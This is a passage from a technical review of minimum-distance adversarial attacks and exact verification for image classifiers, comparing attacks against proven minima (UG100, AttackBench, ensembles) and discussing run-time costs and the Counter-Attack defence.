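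Further constraints keep the pixels in range and require another class's logit to match or exceed that of the original class. The solver then minimises the size of the perturbation. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms need only a few extra linear constraints, and ℓ2 makes the objective quadratic.

Solvers usually handle such problems by branch and bound. They first let every a take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem quick to solve. This relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and more, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. The solver then picks one a, tries it at 0 and at 1, and repeats this within each branch. It discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best adversarial example so far. When no branches remain, that example is provably the closest.

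For example, suppose an image has a single pixel x, currently 0, and the network has one ReLU, h = max(0, x − 0.5), so l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. The class changes when h reaches 0.2, so the true distance is 0.7. If a can be fractional, the constraints allow h to be as large as x/2, and the relaxed minimum is x = 0.4. The solver then branches on a. With a = 0, h is 0 and the class can't change, and with a = 1, h equals x − 0.5 and x must be at least 0.7, so 0.7 is the proven minimum. DeepFool would fail on this network because the ReLU is off at x = 0 and the gradient there is zero.

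If the solver runs out of time, it can still return a range for the distance. In this example, the lower bound after the first step would be 0.4.

Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead checks whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. A binary search over the distance then finds d(x) to any desired precision.

### Why the time grows with the network

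Each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of branches. Depth makes the problem harder because loose limits on one layer's values lead to looser limits on the next. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex could take a few hours to check one input on a network with 300 hidden neurons. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster at finding minimum ℓ∞ distances on small MNIST networks.

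Much of MIPVerify's speed comes from calculating the limits l and u before the search starts. A ReLU needs no on/off variable if l is at least 0, because it is always on, or if u is at most 0, because it is always off. Solving time therefore depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the total. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The network trained to be easy to certify had 121 undecided ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. The network trained on adversarial examples had 546 on average and took 136 seconds.

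A smaller search region also leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. Calculating the limits for all valid images, instead of only those within the radius, raised the average time on the first network from 3.5 to 58 seconds. A heuristic attack can therefore speed up an exact one, because the solver doesn't have to search farther out than an adversarial example the heuristic attack has already found.

The largest network in these tests had over 100,000 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images. But the network had been trained for certification, and it misclassified 73% of the images even without a perturbation. Solving time also depends on how the problem is formulated, and researchers are still looking for better formulations. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to design them, with the minimum-distance problem as a test case.

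### Carlini-Wagner against the proven minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test the Carlini-Wagner attack in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%. They trained a second version on adversarial examples. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran the attack, then searched smaller distances until they had located the minimum to within 0.001. The averages below cover only the runs that finished.

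| Network and norm | Runs finished | Carlini-Wagner | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the six ℓ1 runs as too few and concluded that iterative attacks are close to optimal. But in many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's, so the attack's distance was 43% to 67% too large. If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true ℓ∞ distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's.

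In the worst cases, gradient descent started in a direction away from the closest adversarial example and ended in a local minimum. A small initial step in the right direction corrected this, but finding that direction requires solving the original problem first. Random initial steps made little difference.

The attack's errors may have been larger in the unfinished runs. In the 52 unfinished runs on the ordinary network, its ℓ∞ distances averaged about 0.08, nearly twice the average for the runs that finished.

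### UG100: seven attacks and 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi published a much larger comparison in 2023 as a dataset called UG100. It covers 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each image set, they used three small network designs and trained each in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with extra steps that make the network easier for a solver to analyze. The resulting 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

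They measured ℓ∞ distances with seven methods and kept the smallest result for each image. The methods included PGD (projected gradient descent), the standard fixed-radius attack, and BIM, a close relative. To get a minimum distance from these two, they searched for the smallest radius at which each succeeded. They then ran MIPVerify with each image's smallest distance as the starting upper bound, for up to two hours in the main run. The table shows how much each method overestimated the true distance on average.

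| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44% | 32% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

The more precise averages for the pool are 4.09% and 2.21%. The pool's error was less than 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images.

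No single attack was nearly as accurate as the pool on both datasets. The attacks fail on different images, so one can make up for another's mistakes. Without DeepFool, the pool's error on CIFAR-10 would have risen from 2.2% to 4.0%, and without Brendel-Bethge its error on MNIST would have risen from 4.1% to 6.8%. Removing both the fast gradient sign method and random noise would have changed neither error.

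The pool's errors were also consistent. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line relating its distances to the true ones and measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line. The average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

A faster pool, with far fewer steps for most of the attacks, did about as well, with average errors of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. The slight improvement on CIFAR-10 may come from Brendel-Bethge, whose error fell from 509% to 51%. The slower settings gave it 25 times as many steps, but each step was only a hundredth of the size. In a separate test with limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 model calls, DeepFool wasn't the strongest attack, but it needed very few calls to get results the researchers considered adequate.

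The original pool, the exact runs and the test runs together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or a little over one core-hour for each combination of image and network. The faster pool took about eight hours, or about 0.7 seconds per combination, on one desktop computer with a GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card from 2016.

### Which networks and images UG100 leaves out

These networks are tiny. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, over 300 times as many as the largest. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for reasonably accurate designs that MIPVerify could handle. Five of the six designs have only one layer of ReLUs, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified just 32% to 56% of images correctly.

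The attacks probably come closer to the true minimum on shallow networks like these than on deeper ones. DeepFool's average error here was 6% on CIFAR-10. On the much deeper WRN-28-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's median ℓ2 perturbation was almost three times as large as SuperDeepFool's. The norms differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but DeepFool approximates the decision boundary with a plane, and that approximation is likely to be better when fewer layers bend the boundary.

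The averages also exclude the cases where MIPVerify couldn't prove an optimum, 12% of those on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The solver finished on every image for one CIFAR-10 design but on only 56% of images for the normally trained version of another. The missing cases may include more of the attacks' worst failures, since a poor starting bound gives the solver a larger region to search.

### What an average error means for one prediction

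An overestimate changes the outcome of a safety check only if the permitted disturbance ε is at least the true distance but smaller than the distance the attack returns. If ε is 0.05 and the attack returns 0.06, the check is wrong only if the returned distance is at least 20% too high. If the attack returns 0.051, an error of 2% is enough.

The exact results of Tjeng and colleagues show how often a fixed-radius attack misses adversarial examples within its radius. On one MNIST network, PGD found errors within a radius of 0.1 for 4.11% of test images, and the true figure was 4.38%. On a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4, PGD found errors for 39.22%, and the true figure was 48.98%. This second network misclassified 26.13% of the images before any perturbation, so PGD missed about 43% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example within the radius. It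 was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the distance to the nearest one was close to the radius.

Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack doesn't have to be accurate if its errors are predictable. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, a simple correction would make it as useful as an exact attack for many purposes. They tested a correction meant to leave the estimate above the true distance for only 1% of images. On images they hadn't used to fit it, the actual rate was between 0.9% and 1.3% for 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack pool, and 4.1% for the other.

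The corrected distance might be good enough for an application that can tolerate a known error rate. But it isn't a certificate, because engineers can't tell for which predictions it is still too large. Fitting the correction also requires exact distances for the network, so engineers can't do it for a network too large for the solver. And the error rate may not hold for images unlike those in the sample.

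Guaranteed lower bounds were much less accurate at the time. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best bound from a faster method was less than half the true ℓ∞ distance on average.

Even an exact solver's proof applies only to the network as the solver represents it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with deliberately planted flaws that appear only with particular arithmetic precision or a particular order of operations. MIPVerify wrongly certified these networks as robust.

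### Larger networks

Recent work has measured near-exact distances on somewhat larger networks. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, used distances for 1,000 test images on each of three MNIST networks, the largest of which apparently had four layers of 1,024 neurons. A branch-and-bound verifier had located these distances on a grid with steps of 0.002, about half a grey level.

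Measuring the minimum distance more precisely still takes a lot of computation. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, tried to find ℓ∞ distances to within 0.001 on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons. Their method stores combinations of on and off ReLUs that it has ruled out at a larger radius, so it doesn't check them again at a smaller one. It finished before the time limit for 185 of 1,000 images, compared with 160 without storing these combinations. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, also found that the computation needed for exact verification limited the precision of their distances for some CIFAR and traffic-sign networks.

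None of these three studies compares its distances with those of attacks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) makes a related comparison for larger CIFAR-10 networks, between a proven lower bound on the margin within a fixed ℓ2 radius and the lowest margin that PGD finds there, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. The true minimum lies between the two, so the gap could come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) used a solver that represents each ReLU exactly and found markedly tighter upper bounds than PGD's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that at least some of the gap comes from the attack.

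### Why accurate attacks don't contradict the hardness results

The NP-completeness results concern the hardest networks of each size, while UG100 measures average errors on 18 small trained networks. In a network built from a logical formula, gradients show which pixels help satisfy individual clauses but not which combination satisfies them all. The small errors in UG100 suggest that following gradients on its image classifiers usually leads close to the nearest boundary.

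Finding a close adversarial example is also a different task from proving that none is closer. In UG100, the faster pool of attacks came within a few per cent of the minimum in about a second. MIPVerify started from a distance already found by the original pool, so much of its work went into ruling out anything closer. On one design with just 980 ReLUs, all in one layer, it finished only 56% of the images for the normally trained network. The difficulty that the theory predicts appears on these trained networks mainly in the time the solver needs for a proof, and much less in the attacks' average error.

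## Benchmarks that give every attack the same budget

Exact solvers can measure an attack's error only on small networks. On larger ones, researchers have to compare attacks with each other, and the papers that introduce new attacks are a poor guide because each uses its own networks, software and number of passes. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, allows every attack 2,000 passes on the same networks. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the best result from any of the attacks on every image. The leading attack for each norm scores between 93% and 100%. DeepFool, which uses far fewer passes, scores 67% on an ordinary network.

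### Why the original papers can't be compared

Papers on fixed-radius attacks usually report the share of images fooled at one radius, while papers on minimum-norm attacks report a mean or median distance. A reader can't convert one figure into the other.

Attacks also differ in when they stop. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to measure distances with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a popular software library. ART's versions of PGD kept going after the class had changed and used up the whole permitted radius, so the results were of little use for measuring distance. The team got usable distances by running PGD one small step at a time and stopping at the first change of class.

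### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the network that counts every forward and backward pass for each image. Once an attack has used 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example found during the run, in case the attack returns a worse one. Attacks therefore need no code changes, although AttackBench shortens most versions of Carlini-Wagner so that their search for the penalty weight fits into the budget.

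Fixed-radius attacks don't search for the smallest perturbation, so AttackBench splits the budget across ten runs to find the smallest radius at which they succeed. It doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success until both outcomes have occurred, then narrows the gap between the failing and successful radii by bisection.

The team tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. It ran them against five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, most of which had some defence.

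### What the score means

Suppose a network classifies a share ρ of the unperturbed images correctly. As the permitted perturbation grows, an attack fools it on more of them, and the share still classified correctly falls. Let A be the area under this falling curve and A* the area under the curve for the best result on each image from any attack. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the distance at which the combined attacks have fooled the network on every image. The score is

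(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

It is 1 if the attack matches the best result on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀.

For example, if three correctly classified images have best known distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, then ε₀ is 0.6 and A* is their average, 0.3. An attack that doubles every distance gets 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. The 1.2 counts as 0.6, so A is 0.4 and the score is 0.2/0.3, or 67%. If the third image's best distance were 2.0 instead, the same attack would score 92%, even though it still doubles every distance.

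The score is useful for ranking attacks on one network, but it can't be used to correct a distance. A score of 92% doesn't mean that distances are 8% too large, and a single very robust image can raise the scores of all the attacks.

### Which attacks lead

The table gives the top two attacks for each norm and their percentage scores, averaged over the networks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that, like ALMA, adjusts the balance between distance and misclassification as it runs.

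| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

APGD does surprisingly well for a fixed-radius attack that has to spend its budget on ten separate runs.

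An attack's score can vary widely between networks, which the averages don't show. In the appendix to the extended version, Cinà and colleagues report that DDN scores about 97% to 98% on three of the CIFAR-10 networks, but 89% on one trained for certification and 83% on one whose defence works by making gradients uninformative. ALMA beats DDN on the ordinary network, with 98.9%, but scores only 38% on the one with uninformative gradients. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack drops from 97% to 1% between the same two networks. It still finds an adversarial example for 98% of the images on the second, but at distances that are far too large, which the success rate alone would not show.

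### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scores 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. By default, ART starts the search from five random points and the original from one, so ART runs out of passes before trying smaller radii. For ℓ2 on ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version scores 95.9% and the original 36.2%, and the two use different losses by default.

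DeepFool can use many more passes without performing better. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the original code averaged 28 passes, close to the 34 that three steps with ten classes should take, and scored 67%. ART's version used the full 2,000 passes and scored 48%.

The Brendel-Bethge attack ranked near the bottom, probably because of its software implementation. On the ordinary network, the tested version made over 600 forward passes and no backward passes, which suggests it never got past looking for a starting point. The original code crashed whenever it lacked a misclassified starting point for even one image in a batch.

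### What a small budget gives up

These are the ℓ2 results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-28-10. The trust-region attack limits the length of each step based on how accurate its local approximation of the network has been.

| Attack | Passes per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, original code | 28 | 67.2% |
| Fast gradient method, with a search for the radius | 60 | 45.5% |
| Trust region, shorter run | 81 | 87.6% |
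| Trust region, longer run | 406 | 89.1% |
| Targeted APGD | 1,028 | 98.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, shortened | 1,998 | 96.0% |
| ALMA | 1,998 | 98.9% |
| DDN | 2,000 | 98.0% |

An efficient attack makes much of its improvement within the first hundred passes. For ℓ∞ on the same network, the trust-region attack reached 85% with only 24 passes. Carlini-Wagner usually runs for up to 180,000 passes, but it did only slightly worse on this network when limited to 2,000.

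Some of the appendix's low scores are doubtful. One version of APGD made a single forward pass and succeeded only on images the network already misclassified. By the formula it should score zero, but the appendix gives it 66%. Every attack in the table above succeeded on at least 96% of the images, so this problem is less likely to affect their scores.

Distances also improve early on. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison of SuperDeepFool variants, the recommended variant used 32 gradients to DeepFool's 14, and its median distance was a third smaller.

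Siedel and colleagues compared attacks by run time on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Carlini-Wagner found the smallest ℓ2 perturbations on average, but it took about 40 times as long as their one-step-at-a-time PGD, which still found smaller ones on some images. PGD's run time depends on the distance to the boundary, because it moves in steps of fixed length. The average ℓ2 distance was 0.146 on an ordinary network, or about 30 steps of 0.005, and 1.78 on an adversarially trained one, or more than 350 steps. For the adversarially trained network, the team had to raise the limit from 500 steps to 10,000. Smaller steps gave tighter estimates of the distance but took proportionally longer.

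### Combining attacks

No single attack is best in every case, so Scionis and colleagues combine several into ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They draw on seven minimum-norm attacks, all of which can target particular classes and five of which can also restart from random points. A greedy procedure divides a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among runs of these attacks.

The team chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. Here 100% means matching the whole pool, with up to 1,000 passes for every run. Average scores on the 13 new networks were:

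| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Tripling the budget gained between 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points. For ℓ0, some networks gained more, including one that went from 92.5% to 98.1%.

The paper gives no score for the best single attack, so it doesn't show how much an ensemble improves on it. Instead, it compares its ensembles with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that works at one radius at a time. To get a curve, the team ran AutoAttack at ten radii and joined the points. With 12,000 passes, the ensembles scored at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. But at the single ℓ∞ radius that AutoAttack normally uses, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average.

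AutoAttack also stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. For ℓ∞, its average number of passes per image ranged from 192 on a network that it always fooled to 6,691 on one that it failed to fool on 68% of the images. These averages are consistent with about 200 passes for an image on which AutoAttack succeeds and about 9,700 for one on which it fails. Evaluators would like to reduce the number of passes, and *Less is more* (2025) studies which of AutoAttack's components matter most.

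Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save passes when comparing two networks. If a new network already looks weaker after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, they reject it, since more passes can only make it look worse. This reasoning holds for this pool of attacks, but a better attack might lower the established network's curve too and reverse the order.

### Scores without a known minimum

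All these scores compare an attack with the best perturbations that other attacks found. If every attack in the pool misses a closer adversarial example, the best of them still scores close to 100%. This is plausible because nearly all of them follow gradients and can be misled in the same way. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool doesn't faithfully test defences that hide or distort gradients.

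The reference also changes from one benchmark to the next. A score of 99% in *Adversarial Frontiers* isn't necessarily better than 98% in *AttackBench*, since the pools, networks and limits on each run are different. When someone adds a stronger attack to either pool, the scores of the existing attacks can fall even though their perturbations haven't changed.

A lower bound on the distance would show how much room for improvement remains. Siedel and colleagues tried to get one from CLEVER, the gradient-sampling method, with up to the recommended 512,000 samples. At that setting, processing 500 images on an ordinary network took 18.6 hours on a P100, a data-centre graphics card from 2016, or over two minutes per image. The supposed lower bound was still larger than the distance of an adversarial example that an attack had found for 15% of the images, though such errors were less common than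 with fewer samples. On a second network, trained with random noise and other distortions, the average ℓ∞ estimate was 0.0128, higher than the attacks' average distance of 0.0102.

### Time in a batch and time for one image

Graphics cards work most efficiently on many images at once, so researchers usually run attacks in batches. Throughput is the number of images finished per second. A system that must check each prediction as it arrives depends on the delay, the time from the start of the search to its result.

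Cinà and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 tests in batches of 128 on V100 graphics cards, and their run times appear to cover one batch. AdvLib's version of PGD took 282 seconds for 1,990 passes on the slowest network. That averages 2.2 seconds per image, but the attack processed all 128 images together, so no final result was ready until the full 282 seconds had passed.

The team also ran the leading ℓ∞ attacks on one image at a time, and the same PGD attack then took 10 seconds. If this was on the same network, the batch figure of 2.2 seconds understates the delay by a factor of about 4.5. A single small image can't use the card's full capacity, so a pass on one image takes much more than 1/128 as long as a pass on 128.

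Batching can also distort comparisons between attacks. In another library, BIM took 692 seconds per batch, though it made almost the same number of passes as PGD. On single images, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PGD took 10.0. This is probably because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own radius, so the other library has to split the batch up.

The effect can even reverse a ranking. The original DeepFool code processes one image at a time and used 28 passes per image, at a rate of 33 seconds per 128 images. Another library's version processes images in a batch and took only 21 seconds for the same number, although it used 161 passes per image.

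## Counting passes against a real-time deadline

A search for the closest adversarial example takes tens to thousands of passes through the network, while an ordinary prediction takes one. The usual objection to running such a search in a deployed system is based on this count, but whether the search is too slow also depends on the time per pass and the deadline. Most searches are too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames per second, many by a factor of ten or more. Several are fast enough when a decision can wait a few seconds, and Marro and Lombardi have proposed a defence that runs an attack on every input.

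### Where the objection comes from

In their 2023 paper on unitary-gradient networks, Brau and colleagues call the existing techniques for computing boundary distance "computationally expensive and hence not suited for online applications". They cite DDN, ALMA and FMN as attempts at faster algorithms, but reject them all because they need multiple forward and backward steps.

The only source they cite for this is their own earlier work on minimal perturbations, in which Brau and colleagues describe the computation these searches require in terms of passes. Neither the 2022 preprint of that work nor the main text of the 2023 paper reports run times or gives a deadline that a search would have to meet.

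*Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial with the same first author, similarly argues that the NP-completeness of exact verification rules out even soft real-time use on networks of interesting size. (In a soft real-time system, a late answer loses value but doesn't count as a failure.) Brau and colleagues add that verifiers that solve an easier, relaxed problem are still too slow. Again they give no times.

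These arguments may well be right for many systems, but needing multiple passes doesn't necessarily make an attack too slow. If a small network takes 0.05 ms per pass, 200 passes take 10 ms.

### A camera with 33 milliseconds per frame

Suppose a forward pass takes 5 ms, a backward pass takes 10 ms, and the system must finish each frame before the next arrives, 33 ms later. The prediction uses 5 ms. The remaining 28 ms are enough for a backward pass at the original image, then one more forward pass and one more backward pass.

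The table applies these assumed times to the pass counts from earlier sections, for a network with ten classes.

| Search | Passes | Time | Multiple of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Outer Boundary | 17 forward, 1 backward | 95 ms | 3 |
| DeepFool, three steps | 3 forward, 30 backward | 315 ms | 10 |
| DDN, FMN or ALMA, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 1.5 s | 45 |
| DDN, FMN or ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1,000 forward, 1,000 backward | 15 s | 450 |
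| Iterative penalty, 120,000 steps | 120,000 forward, 120,000 backward | 30 min | 55,000 |

DeepFool needs another 5 ms to confirm that the class has changed. The last row shows the longest possible run of the method Brau and colleagues used to obtain reference distances. That method often stopped early, but it would still take minutes per image. Nobody proposes it for online use, so the rows for DDN, FMN and ALMA are the fairest test of the 2023 claim, which holds easily at these speeds.

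Parallel computation can shorten the first two searches. DeepFool's ten gradients at each step are independent, so an implementation can compute them together on a batch of ten copies of the image. If the batch took no longer than a single image, three steps and the final check would take 50 ms.

Fast Outer Boundary could even meet the deadline. It could test 31 evenly spaced points in one batch, which narrows the interval as much as five halvings, so three batches would replace the 15 successive halvings. The prediction, one gradient and the three batches would take 30 ms if a batch of 31 were as fast as one image. However, this search was among the least accurate in Brau and colleagues' tests.

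DDN, FMN and ALMA gain much less from parallel hardware. Each of their steps starts where the previous one ended, so 100 steps take at least 100 times as long as one.

The few measured times for single images roughly match the assumptions. In the *AttackBench* tests, the PGD search on a single image averaged about 5 ms per pass. In Mikołajczyk and colleagues' measurements, DeepFool on ResNet-50 took about as long as four frames for small images and nine for larger ones. These times come from a data-centre card and a desktop graphics card. A processor in a car or a drone has less power and cooling available, so a pass through the same network may take longer there.

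A slow search could still check some frames. If DeepFool takes 320 ms, the system can check about one frame in ten, and each result arrives almost ten frames late. But a boundary distance applies to one input. The next frame may differ from the checked one by more than that distance, and then the result doesn't cover it.

### Costs that a pass count leaves out

Computing a gradient takes memory as well as time. During an ordinary prediction, a simple network can discard each layer's output once it has computed the next layer's. A backward pass reuses those outputs, so the system normally has to keep them all. If 50 layers each produce 1 MB of output, a prediction needs about 2 MB to store outputs, but a gradient needs 50 MB. Copying the image ten times to speed up DeepFool raises this to 500 MB.

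Some accelerators can run only forward passes. The system could then estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time, but even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values. At 5 ms per forward pass, one gradient would take about 15 seconds.

The search can also run on a copy of the network, on a processor that can compute gradients. If the accelerator uses lower-precision arithmetic, the copy may give slightly different answers, so any adversarial example found on the copy needs a forward pass on the accelerator to confirm that it works there too.

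Run times also vary between inputs, so a system with a deadline has to plan for the slow cases. Engineers can stop every search at a time limit, but then they must decide whether to accept or flag a prediction whose search didn't finish. Accepting these predictions may let through some that a longer search would have shown to be unstable, while flagging them will reject some that are stable.

### A check at a fixed radius can stop early

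A safety check only has to determine whether an adversarial example exists within the largest expected disturbance, ε, so the search can stop as soon as it finds one.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, measured how much time it saves to stop an attack once it succeeds. They ran PGD on 12 networks trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 1,000 iterations per image. Successful attacks took a median of only two or three iterations. The standard PGD implementations in three popular libraries don't check for success along the way, so they always run every iteration.

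The team also shortened many of the failed searches. Their version of PGD always takes steps of the same size, and the direction depends only on the gradient at the current point. When a step goes past ε, the attack moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. If the search returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps forever, so it can stop without changing the result. To detect this efficiently, the program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation.

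The table shows four of the networks. The last column gives the time the median failed search would take at the assumed pass times, including the final forward pass.

| Network | Median iterations, success | Median iterations, failure | Iterations saved by detecting cycles | Time for a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 3 | 82 | 91% | 1.2 s |
| ViT-B-ConvStem, ImageNet | 3 | 578 | 42% | 8.7 s |
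| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 34 | 96% | 0.5 s |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1,000 | 2% | 15 s |

A typical successful search of three iterations would take 50 ms, which is close to the deadline. But the search only ends this quickly when the prediction is unstable. If the network is robust, the attack will fail on most predictions, and those are the ones the system is meant to act on. Each failed search takes at least half a second in this example, and nobody knows in advance which inputs will take that long.

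A low limit on iterations would cap the run time but miss some adversarial examples. On the Improving_edm network, successful searches had a median of two iterations but a mean of eight, so a few must have taken far longer.

A cycle shows only that this particular run will never succeed, not that the prediction is stable. When Doldo and colleagues restarted the search from a random point after each cycle, the share of images that survived on one CIFAR-100 network fell from 38.93% to 38.68%. Without the restarts, the search would have counted about 25 more of the 10,000 test images as stable.

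### Counter-Attack

Marro and Lombardi's defence, Counter-Attack, runs an untargeted attack on each input when it arrives. If the attack finds an adversarial example within ε of the input, the system flags the input for a person or a slower model instead of returning a prediction.

With an exact attack, this check is guaranteed to catch any perturbation of size at most ε that changes the predicted class. Suppose someone changes an input x into x′ in this way. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is an adversarial example for x′ within ε. An exact attack on x′ will therefore find x or something closer, and the system will flag x′.

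The check also makes larger attacks harder. Suppose x is 0.8 from the decision boundary and ε is 0.5. Without Counter-Attack, an attacker only needs to move the input slightly more than 0.8. With it, the new input must also be more than 0.5 past the boundary, so the attacker has to move it more than 1.3.

The guarantee extends to other norms, sometimes at a much smaller radius. If Counter-Attack uses the ℓ2 norm with ε = 0.5, it also covers every ℓ1 perturbation up to 0.5, because a perturbation's ℓ2 size is never larger than its ℓ1 size. For ℓ∞, the radius is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of input values. On an image with 3,072 values, that is 0.009, or about two grey levels out of 255.

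Marro and Lombardi also compare how hard it is to run the defence with how hard it is to evade it. Running it with an exact attack is NP-hard. To evade it from further away than ε, an attacker has to find a misclassified input with no differently classified point within ε. Even checking one candidate requires proving that no such point exists, which is a coNP-complete problem. The attacker's whole problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most complexity theorists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than any in NP.

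This reverses the usual situation, in which the defender has the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network stable around even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while attacking a finished network is only NP-complete. They suggest this is one reason attackers so often defeat defences that rely on training.

The comparison gives less protection in practice than it seems to. It concerns the hardest networks, and Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy when the attacker is allowed to move the input much further than ε. An attacker could push the input deep into another class's region, as many fixed-radius attacks already do.

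The exact version is also far too slow for the camera. Tjeng and colleagues' solver took 3.5 seconds per image, even on a small digit classifier trained to be easy to certify.

A heuristic attack is faster, but it gives only half of the guarantee. Every prediction it flags is unstable, but it can miss other unstable predictions. The argument about x and x′ therefore fails, because the search from x′ may not find x even though x is within ε.

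Heuristic attacks can be accurate on average, as they were on small networks in UG100, but average accuracy is not enough here because the attacker chooses x′. For example, the attacker could look for a point where the gradient is close to zero or leads the search in the wrong direction. The error rate on ordinary test images doesn't measure how often such an attempt would succeed.

Marro and Lombardi suggest combining a heuristic attack with a method that computes a lower bound on the distance. The system would flag the input if the attack finds an example within ε and accept the prediction if the lower bound is above ε. Only the remaining cases would need an exact solver or a person.

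### Longer deadlines and faster hardware

Many systems have much more than 33 ms. If a doctor reads a scan later that day, or a company reviews an app before publishing it, a search of 1.5 or even 15 seconds causes no noticeable delay. The pass counts don't rule out online use in these cases.

The search still uses computing power. A service that makes a million predictions a day at 5 ms each needs about 1.4 hours of processor time. Adding a 100-step search to every prediction raises this to over 400 hours, enough to keep about 17 processors running all day.

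Faster hardware or a smaller network could bring some searches within the camera's deadline. Passes would have to run about ten times as fast as assumed for DeepFool, and about 45 times as fast for a 100-step attack. The speed objection may therefore weaken over time.

The attack would still give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Engineers could use the extra speed to run more restarts and different attacks, which would catch more unstable predictions. But a failed search wouldn't prove that a prediction is stable.

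An exact solver gives a proof, but faster hardware helps it much less. In the worst case, each extra undecided ReLU doubles the work, so a processor 1,000 times as fast could handle only about ten more in the same time. One way to avoid this is to build networks that produce a certificate in a single forward pass, as Brau and colleagues proposed in 2023.

### Attackers can make a system abstain

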